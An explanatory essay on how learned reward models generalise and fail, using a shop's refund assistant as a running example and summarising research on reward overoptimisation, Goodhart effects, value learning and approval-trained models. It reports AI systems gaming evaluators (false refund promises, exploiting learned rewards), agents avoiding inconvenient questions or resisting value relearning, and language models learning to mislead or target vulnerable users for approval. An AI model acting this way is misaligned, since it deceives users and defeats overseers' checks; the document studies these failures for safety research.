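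Length can turn a harmless error into a serious one. If the evaluator wrongly adds 0.05 for every polite message, the error is at most 0.2 over four steps but can reach 2 over forty, which is more than the whole difference between a good refund and a bad one. New judges change what counts as a correct prediction, so an evaluator that predicts the old managers perfectly may be wrong about the new ones. The order is only rough, though. An evaluator could work well at another branch and fail on the assistant's next version.

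### How low error can lead to a bad policy

The step from the old policy to a better one causes the most trouble, because the evaluator itself determines which histories the new policy leads to. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that an evaluator can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret, one that does much worse than the best policy available.

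Suppose the shop's judged histories are of three kinds:

| Kind of history | Share of the judged histories | Managers' value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then pay | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pay, then ask | 39% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Promise a refund, pay nothing, close the case | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator is completely wrong about false promises, but they are so rare that its average error is only 0.01. If the shop tests it on random pairs of histories of different kinds, it picks the one that managers prefer 96% of the time. An assistant trained to maximise the evaluator's score will still make false promises to everybody. The evaluator gives that policy 1, the managers give it 0, and the regret is 0.9.

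The argument has four steps:

1. The average error counts each kind of history in proportion to its share of the data.
2. A kind with share p can therefore have an error as large as ε/p when the average error is ε.
3. A policy that maximises the score moves towards histories that the evaluator overrates.
4. Their share then rises, here from 1% to 100%, and so does the average error.

A low enough error does rule this out for any particular set of data that contains every kind of history. For a worse history to beat the best one, the evaluator's errors on the two must add up to at least the difference in their true values. In this example, that means

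regret ≤ ε / (share of the rarest kind)

If the shop reduced the average error to 0.001, the regret would be at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. But no single error level is safe for all data. If false promises made up one history in a thousand, an evaluator with an average error of 0.001 could again score them at 1. Fluri and colleagues proved general versions of both results, and showed that similar problems remain when designers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

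For whole histories, the guarantee is too weak to use. If the data come from an assistant that picks at random among four actions for ten steps, each sequence of actions has a 1 in 1,048,576 share of the data. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would then require an average error of about one ten-millionth. Real evaluators can do much better than this, because what they learn from one history also applies to similar ones. The theorem shows that a disaster is possible despite a good test result, but it doesn't show how often disasters happen.

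### When the danger shrinks

The evaluator is safer if the new policy mostly produces histories that were common in the data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a number on this. For a new policy, they bound the gap between the average score the evaluator gives and the average true value:

gap ≤ C · √(average squared error on the judged histories)

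C² = Σ (new share)² / (old share)

The sum runs over the kinds of history. If each kind makes up the same share of the policy's histories as of the judged ones, C is 1. If the policy makes false promises to everybody, C² is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so C is 10. The average squared error in the example is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, so the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the evaluator's actual error on this policy.

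If the new policy instead asks first in 90% of cases, pays first in 5% and makes false promises in 5%, C falls to 1.27 and the bound falls to 0.13, while the actual gap is 0.05. If the policy does something that never occurred in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in situations and one for the change in policy. If 90% of the judged cases were about lamps and 10% about kettles, and the shop now gets equal numbers of both, the factor for situations is 1.67. Because the factors multiply, an evaluator that works well when only the product or only the policy is new may still fail when both change at once. The shop also can't calculate the average squared error from its comparisons, because they don't reveal the true values.

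A pessimistic policy needs less data coverage than a greedy one. A greedy policy takes whichever action the evaluator scores highest, so the data must cover every action that some plausible evaluator might score highest. A pessimistic policy lowers the scores of options with little evidence behind them. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. If the old assistant took the best action in a quarter of cases, the pessimistic policy's coverage factor is 4. If plausible evaluators also give the highest score to actions the assistant took once in a hundred cases, the greedy policy's factor could be 100. However, pessimism is harder to implement because the system must estimate how much evidence each option has.

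### Learning incidental features

The failure that Fluri and colleagues proved possible had already appeared in experiments. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained evaluators on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program made the comparisons from the task's true reward, and the evaluators' inputs included everything that affected that reward. The researchers then trained one policy on each evaluator and another on the true reward.

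| Task | Evaluator's accuracy on new pairs | Evaluator's score: its own policy / true-reward policy | Success rate: its own policy / true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The middle column shows that the evaluator scored the bad policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward in all three tasks. If the training had failed to find a high-scoring policy, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher.

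In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly every judged history. The evaluator therefore learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a shorter distance to the mouth. Moving that way does shorten the distance until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated with success in the data, so the evaluator rewarded speed, and the robot folded its arm and spun. The evaluator had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test pairs, but none of those pairs included an arm spinning that fast.

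Tien and colleagues found several things that made this worse:

- Irrelevant inputs: the more joint angles and speeds the evaluator saw in the reaching task, the worse the policy became.
- Noisy judgements: test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. In one comparison, evaluators with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than evaluators with 98.5%.
- Hidden information: when the evaluator couldn't see the food, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it.

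The hidden food is like an account lookup that the shop leaves out of the evaluator's input. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information hurt the evaluator far more than it hurt the agent.

The obvious remedies didn't work well. Penalising the robot for leaving the training data made its behaviour worse, because the robot learned to exploit the program that measured how far it had strayed. In a preliminary test, performance was also poor after 50 rounds of fresh comparisons from the current policy. But judging new behaviour during training was important in the 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that fresh judgements are necessary but may not be enough.

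Simpler rewards caused fewer problems. For a simulated running robot whose reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, an evaluator trained on the largest set of comparisons correctly preferred the good policy. In the scratching task, performance improved drastically when the researchers gave the evaluator an input indicating whether the robot had scratched properly. All the judgements were artificial, so the experiments don't show how often human judgements lead to these errors.

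### Learning from ranked demonstrations

An evaluator can also work well beyond the data it was trained on. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ranked a set of mediocre histories from worst to best and trained an evaluator to reproduce the ranking. They then trained a policy on the evaluator's score, a method they called T-REX.

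A ranking shows the direction in which histories improve, which imitation ignores. Suppose the shop's assistant settled the same complaint in nine, seven and five minutes, and managers ranked the faster histories higher. An imitator would aim for five minutes. An evaluator fitted to the ranking may learn that faster is better, so a policy trained on it could get down to two minutes, but it could also start closing every case immediately without settling the complaints.

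For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 full playthroughs from successive stages of an agent's training. They cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from these playthroughs, but used longer clips for Enduro, where short ones didn't work. In each pair, the clip from the better playthrough started no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encouraged the evaluator to reward progress. They hid the game's score from the evaluator. Afterwards they checked whether the evaluator's scores rose with the game's, including on playthroughs much better than any in the data.

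| Game | Best demonstration | Trained policy | Did the evaluator's scores track the true ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In five of them, the evaluator had learned something that held beyond the demonstrations. In the other two, Q*bert and Pong, it extrapolated badly, which the final scores alone don't show. The largest apparent success was in Q*bert, where the policy had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge. No demonstration contained this trick, and it happened to earn points. In Pong, the evaluator gave higher scores to long games than to winning ones.

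Most of these rankings came from the true scores. When online workers watched videos and ranked pairs of demonstrations from the same games, they agreed with the true ranking on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of eight games. *TROFI* (2025) applies the method to fixed collections of histories, only some of which people have ranked.

The difference in tasks may explain why T-REX extrapolated well and the evaluators of Tien and colleagues did not. Progress in Breakout or Beam Rider mostly means more of what the ranked games already show, so a rule such as "more is better" works for much longer there than in feeding someone, where the robot has to stop at the right place. In the shop, more politeness or speed stops being an improvement at some point, so the evaluator needs judged histories from both sides of that point.

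### What pretrained models add

The evaluators in those experiments had to learn everything from the comparisons. Current evaluators usually start from a language model or a vision-language model, which also processes images. Such a model may already represent features like "scratched" or "spilled" before anyone judges a history.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) show how much an evaluator's performance depends on its starting model. They fitted many evaluators to the same two collections of preferences. On mathematics, evaluators built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is good at mathematics, outperformed evaluators built on Llama models ten times as large. The preferences were the same, so the advantage must have come mostly from what the Qwen model had already learned.

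*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained specifically to score robot histories, was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general models. The leading general models still had large gaps in accuracy, which varied between robot bodies and between scenes. Evaluators that were more accurate on recordings also led to better robot policies, both in simulation and on real robots. This is a better result than Tien and colleagues obtained, perhaps because the recordings came from many robots and places instead of one narrow source.

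Pretraining also brings new weaknesses. An evaluator that reads the task as a sentence can be sensitive to its phrasing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language evaluators can give contradictory rewards to the same history of robot movements when the task is paraphrased.

### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Malik and colleagues built *RewardBench 2* to test evaluators on single answers. It has 1,865 questions, most of them unpublished and from real users. In five of its six subject areas, the evaluator must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best evaluator in the published results averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u.

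They then tested whether a good benchmark score predicts good results in use. Across 113 evaluators, the score correlated at 0.87 with results when the evaluator picked the best of 16 answers from a fixed model. When they trained a model on the evaluator's score instead, evaluators with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring evaluators did much worse, because they had started from a different base model than the model being trained or had learned from different kinds of questions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top evaluators on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training.

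*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators on whole histories of agents using websites. Experts judged 1,302 histories and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. Where two experts judged the same history, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 language-model evaluators had a precision above 69.8%, so at least three in ten of the histories they passed were failures according to the experts. Hand-written rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but missed 44% of the successes. Side effects were much harder to judge, and GPT-4o mini was right only about 7% of the time when it flagged one.

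The best evaluator, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 94.6% on simple tasks in a company's business software and 63.0% on tasks that combined several steps in the same software. This fits the expectation that longer histories are harder to judge, but precision also falls when agents succeed less often. An evaluator that passes 80% of successes and 10% of failures has a precision of 89% if half the histories are successes, and 47% if a tenth are. For the same reason, 69.8% and the experts' 89.3% are not directly comparable.

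These scores are from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced every evaluator on the list. The experts' labels may also be less reliable than 89.3% suggests. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had another expert re-examine 30 histories that the experts had marked as successes, and this expert rejected 8. In one of them, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a screenshot from a phone. The paper's own evaluator also agreed with people less about how the agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

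In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted partway through a software agent's run whether it would pass the benchmark's tests. They tested the system on each agent in turn after training it on all the others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the system stopped about 35% of runs early and was right about 95% of them. Across three benchmarks, its accuracy ranged from 89% to 97%. Evidently some signs of failure, such as retrying the same edit and getting the same error message, carry over between agents.

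This is good evidence of generalisation to new policies, but the problem was easier than the shop's. The system could wait whenever it was unsure, the new agent worked on a benchmark that other agents had already attempted, and the labels came from automatic tests. *AgentLens* (2026) addresses what it calls lucky passes, and provides quality scores for coding histories with notes on wasted steps and where the agent went off course. Its researchers knew of no earlier public dataset that combined these. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is another benchmark for evaluators of whole histories. None of these results show how the shop's evaluator will behave on refunds, so the shop has to run its own tests.

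### Holding out policies and situations

The usual test is to hold out a random tenth of the judged pairs during training and then check the evaluator's predictions on them. This detects an evaluator that has memorised its data, but it tests only the easiest kind of generalisation. Tien and colleagues' evaluators passed it.

A harder test leaves whole groups of histories out of training. If the shop has judgements on four versions of the assistant and five types of product, it can train on three versions and test on the fourth, then train on every product except kettles and test on kettles. It should repeat this for each version and product, as Shi and colleagues did for each agent. All clips from one history must stay on the same side of the split, or the evaluator will be tested on histories it was partly trained on.

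Suppose the evaluator's accuracy is 90% on random pairs, 82% on the fourth version and 66% on kettles. The shop then knows that it needs judgements on each new product before it relies on the scores. It still doesn't know how accurate the evaluator will be on a fifth version trained to maximise the evaluator's scores, because nobody trained the fourth version that way.

The test should cover many different complaints. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, an average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can be estimated to within 0.14 with 95% confidence using 100 complaints, and to within 0.04 using 1,000. Having the assistant attempt each complaint more times does not narrow these margins.

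### Comparing with the judges' own agreement

An accuracy of 75% may be poor or close to the best achievable, depending on how often managers agree with each other. The shop should have two managers judge the same test pairs and measure their agreement separately for each held-out group. If managers agree on 92% of kettle cases and the evaluator matches them on 66%, it can still improve a lot. If they agree on only 68%, collecting more judgements will not help much.

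However, an evaluator can agree with managers more often than they agree with each other. If two managers share a usual answer to each pair but each departs from it at random about 15% of the time, they will agree with each other about 75% of the time, while an evaluator that always predicts the usual answer will match each of them about 85% of the time. This test can't reveal mistakes that managers share, such as missing a false message.

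### Changing one thing at a time

The shop can find incidental features by editing a history in one respect and scoring it again.

| Change to the history | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Move the payment ahead of the question | Fall |
| Delete the account lookup but keep "I've checked your account" | Fall |
| Add a courier's damage report that the assistant reads before paying first | Rise |
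| Reword the assistant's messages without changing their meaning | Stay the same |
| Make the apology twice as long | Stay about the same |

Managers should judge some of the edited pairs too, since the right-hand column is only the designers' guess. Small changes in score are normal, so the shop needs a limit on how large a change is acceptable. Malik and colleagues use questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and check that scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

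*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automated the search for revealing changes. The program takes a stretch of a history, replays it from the same starting point with different actions, and shows both versions with their average scores. It looks for pairs that are short and similar but have very different scores, and that start where the choice of action matters most. Because the program plays out the alternative in the simulated environment, it can't produce an impossible history. Someone editing by hand can easily create one, for example by changing the customer's answer but not the assistant's reply to it.

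An experiment tested this in a small grid world where an agent rescues people from a fire. A neural network that stood in for a human user learned from the pairs to predict the evaluator's scores on new histories, though not perfectly. The experiment didn't test whether real people learn as much. A wrong response to one of these changes is strong evidence of a fault, but correct responses show only that the evaluator handles the changes people thought to test.

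### Collecting judgements where the policy now goes

Once the shop has trained a new assistant on the evaluator's score, it should run the new version and a trusted older one on the same complaints and have managers compare the results. If the evaluator scores the new version higher but the managers prefer the old one, the evaluator has failed in the way Tien and colleagues found. The shop can't replace this test with one on old histories, because it collected those before the new version existed.

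If managers judge only the new version's histories, they will miss any good way of handling complaints that the evaluator underrates, because the new version will avoid it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that regret depends on how well new judgements cover a range of policies, from the one that scores best under the evaluator to the one that scores best under people's true values. The true values are unknown, so the method covers a set of plausible ones. The shop could approximate this by having managers also judge histories from older versions, partly trained versions, and staff who handle complaints well.

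Testing will still miss some rare failures. If managers read 200 new histories and find no false promises, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 complaints a month, that rate would mean 150 customers each month never receive their money.

### Checking calibration

An evaluator is calibrated if its predicted chances match how often the predicted outcomes happen. To check this, the shop can collect the pairs where the evaluator gave one history a 90% chance of being chosen and count how often managers chose it. If they chose it in 140 of 200 pairs, or 70%, the evaluator is overconfident. Dividing all its score differences by 2.6 would lower a 90% prediction to 70%. This doesn't change the ranking, so it helps only if the shop also subtracts written penalties or sends close cases to a manager.

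The shop should check calibration separately for each held-out group and again on the new assistant's histories. An evaluator's probabilities may be well calibrated for lamps but far too extreme for fridges. Good calibration alone doesn't make an evaluator useful. If the shop shuffles the order of the two histories in each pair, an evaluator that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish good refunds from bad ones.

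## Choosing actions by the evaluator's score

The shop can use a tested evaluator in two ways. It can have the assistant draft several ways of handling a case and choose the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. Or it can train the assistant until it normally behaves in ways that score highly. Both methods favour histories that the evaluator overrates. A sufficiently capable assistant may also raise its score by changing the people who judge.

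### The best of 1,000 histories

Suppose the true values of the assistant's possible histories follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's errors follow another such curve, independent of the first, and

score = true value + error

The shop generates 1,000 histories and picks the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen history's expected score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Values and errors vary equally, so on average half of that score is error, and the history's expected true value is only about 2.3.

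Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both means are 0, it is

expected true value = score × (variance of the values) / (variance of the values + variance of the errors)

| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
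| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The worst evaluator in the table produces the most impressive score, so a shop that looked only at scores would choose it.

Selection still helps here, because a history picked at random is worth 0 on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, picking from a million histories instead of 1,000 raises the expected true value from 2.3 to 3.4. As the number of histories grows, the chosen history's score overestimates its true value by more, but the expected true value never falls.

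### When a few errors are enormous

That reassurance depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

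Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Among 1,000 histories, the largest error is typically about 38, while the best true value is about 3.2. The history with the highest score is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value averages about 0.08. With a million histories, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the average true value of the top-scoring history falls to 0.003, so the shop would do about as well by picking at random.

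Developers usually try to contain errors by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the assistant before training. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Hong and colleagues used for errors in models of people:

D = Σ π(h) · ln(π(h) / π_ref(h))

The sum is over histories, π is the new policy, and π_ref is the reference policy. Picking the best of 1,000 histories gives a divergence of at most about 5.9.

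Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. In the example, the reference assistant produces an error above 1,000 once in a million histories. A policy that produces such histories 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least about 10 with a divergence of only 0.08. Errors above a million give the same gain if they occur just once in 100,000 histories, and the divergence drops to 0.00015. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the assistant's ordinary behaviour and its true value hardly change.

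With the bell curves of the first example, getting a score of 1,000 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 2,500, so the penalty would prevent it. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if values and errors are independent and both have light tails, and the values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value as far as one likes.

They then looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. One model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strange inputs with high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in average score.

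This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the researchers could observe the scores but not the errors. The errors also probably depend on the true values. The proof about heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

Capping the evaluator's score at 1 rules out unlimited errors, but a bounded error can still do serious harm. In the theorem by Fluri and colleagues, for example, a policy steers toward a rare kind of history that the evaluator badly overrates.

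### How far selection can go

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised for a small evaluator's score and checked the results with the large model.

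The large model's score rose, peaked and fell, while the small evaluator's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, which means selecting so hard for a score that it stops tracking what the judges want. With d = √D, these curves fitted the large model's score:

- Best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score under best-of-n sampling would peak at 1 when d = 2, which means picking from about 150 answers, and fall back to 0 at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-n using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

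Independent bell-curve errors like those in the best-of-1,000 example can't produce this fall, so the errors of real evaluators must either not be independent or not follow a bell curve.

Larger evaluators and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the evaluator, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

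These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate evaluator. They used GPT-4's choices to measure quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

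Neither study showed exactly how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed this with a simple model. They proved that the gain in average true value over the reference policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min(D, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given request. The reasoning resembles the best-of-1,000 example. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they provide no evidence about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the request. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

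If σ and p are both 1 and divergence is unlimited, the gain is at most 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise the bound by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that developers should let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Tests of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve that grows with the square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score reached. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

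The close fit is a little surprising, because in the model, comparing two responses provides no evidence about a third, whereas an evaluator is meant to generalise. The researchers also selected from existing responses instead of training a policy, and chose the pairs without looking at their quality. Judgements collected where the current policy is going wrong might be more useful.

### Hibbard's 2001 proposal

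Even if the evaluator made no errors, an agent could still change the people whose reactions it predicts. Hibbard's first proposal had this flaw.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness.

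Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected on Read the Sequences that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that accurately recognizes human expressions.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) raised a similar objection. A machine rewarded for happy expressions would get the most reward by producing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness. If the designers required real people, it could drug them, and if they banned drugs, it could manipulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each rule blocks one method, but the machine still seeks the highest count of happy expressions, which leaves out nearly everything else people care about.

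Hibbard's reply works against smiley faces and animatronics, which a better recogniser would reject, but not against drugged people, who might really be happy. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy.

### Asking present people about the future

Hibbard's later design avoids this by having people's present selves rate the future. To write this as a formula, Hibbard makes value a function of three histories:

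u(h_m, h_x, h′)

The agent learns its model of people from h_m. At the end of h_x, the modelled people rate the future h′. Hibbard sets h_x equal to h_m because setting it equal to h′ would let future people rate their own lives.

Suppose an assistant can help a person or alter them:

| Future | Present self's rating | Future self's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant helps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The assistant alters the person | 0.1 | 1 |

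An agent that uses the future self's ratings alters the person, because altering scores 1 and helping scores 0.8. If it uses the present self's ratings instead, it helps, because helping scores 0.8 and altering scores only 0.1. It then gains nothing by making the future self easier to please, since it doesn't use that self's ratings.

For the same reason, Hibbard counts only people who are alive when the acting agent starts. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by creating new people who are easy to satisfy.

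If the present self sees only a cheerful person in the short interval it explores, the rating might be 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the agent would then alter the person.

An ordinary evaluator has similar protection if the shop fits it once to judgements made before the assistant started work, because the assistant can't change those judgements. The protection weakens when the shop collects new judgements from managers who have spent months with the assistant.

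### Values that change for good reasons

Using old ratings forever would be a mistake too. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He expects people to become richer, better educated and more intelligent, and thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI kept serving their old values, so his agent keeps relearning what people value.

Hibbard admits that relearning could be risky. The agent relearns because its definition requires it, not because its current goal favours it. Serving the different values of later people may count as a loss by present people's ratings, so the agent might have a reason to block the relearning or to stop people from changing.

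In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard added a test to discourage the agent from changing people to suit itself. It compares how people at two times rate the same events:

δ = later people's rating − earlier people's rating

In the strictest version, a history has value 0 if δ is ever positive. Altering the person gives δ = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so that history has value 0. Helping gives δ = 0, so the rule doesn't apply.

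Hibbard also considered adding up the differences over time, with or without extra weight on later ones. Suppose δ is −0.4 at one step and 0.3 at the next. This history fails the strict test but passes if the differences are simply added, because the sum is −0.1. If the second difference counts double, the total is 0.2 and the history fails.

All three versions can block changes that people would welcome. Suppose someone rates a life full of chamber music at 0.5, and would rate it at 0.8 after music lessons. Then δ is 0.3, and an assistant that arranged the lessons would get no credit for that increase, while an assistant that made the person harder to please would pass.

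Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined the problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extended the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's preferences can change and the AI can influence the change. They showed that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influence that people don't want. They also compared eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for, and found that each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious.

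A cautious rule would allow an action only if every version of the person prefers its result to what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If both selves rate doing nothing at 0.5, helping passes, but altering fails because the present self rates altering at only 0.1. The rule would also prevent an assistant from helping a smoker quit if the smoker doesn't want to now but would later be glad to have quit. Whether that is a fault depends on how much say people should have over their future selves, and data about their preferences can't settle that question.

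### Agents that steer their own learning

An agent that is still learning its values can influence what it learns without changing anyone, for instance by avoiding a question whose answer would be inconvenient. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example called "Cake or Death".

The agent assigns probability 0.5 to cakes being good and 0.5 to deaths being good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask beforehand which is good. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

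If it asks, it will be certain afterwards and act on the answer. But suppose it values those later actions by its present, undecided values. One cake then counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, so asking has an expected value of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

The agent therefore doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge later actions by its current values. If it judges them by the values it will have learned by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

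That correction isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that it will hear "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can get 1.5 for three deaths, so it again avoids the question. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would instead go to great lengths to hear the same answer.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics:

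expected probability that u is right, after any action = present probability that u is right

Here u is any set of values the agent considers possible. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must already believe that the answer is cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. It can still learn from answers it can't predict.

Even this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent will learn that whichever option is harder is the right one, but it doesn't yet know which is harder. Its expected belief that cake is right stays at 50%, so it meets the condition, yet it still does better by remaining ignorant. Armstrong therefore also requires the equation to hold given any fact about the world.

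The shop's assistant could face a milder version of this. If it chooses when to ask for guidance and which manager to ask, it may get higher scores by asking the lenient manager or asking late on a Saturday. Armstrong lists similar tactics, including leading questions and ambiguous wording. The shop could prevent some of these tactics by choosing the manager at random.

He also describes an indifferent agent, which gets no benefit from blocking or encouraging an approved change in its values. It pursues its old values until the change and its new ones afterwards. It has no motive to interfere with its teachers, but presumably also none to seek them out or protect them from interference by others.

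### Experiments in training on approval

Today's systems can win approval by misleading people, which is often easier than changing their values. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on reading questions and programming problems, using rewards meant to reflect human approval. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

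Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The researchers hadn't told the models to deceive anyone. A method for detecting models deliberately trained to deceive did not work on these models.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants on feedback from simulated users. The assistants reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistants learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 50 conversations would include one with a vulnerable user on average, and would have a 36%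 chance of including none.

Extra safety training and having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler.

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Other changes may have contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment.

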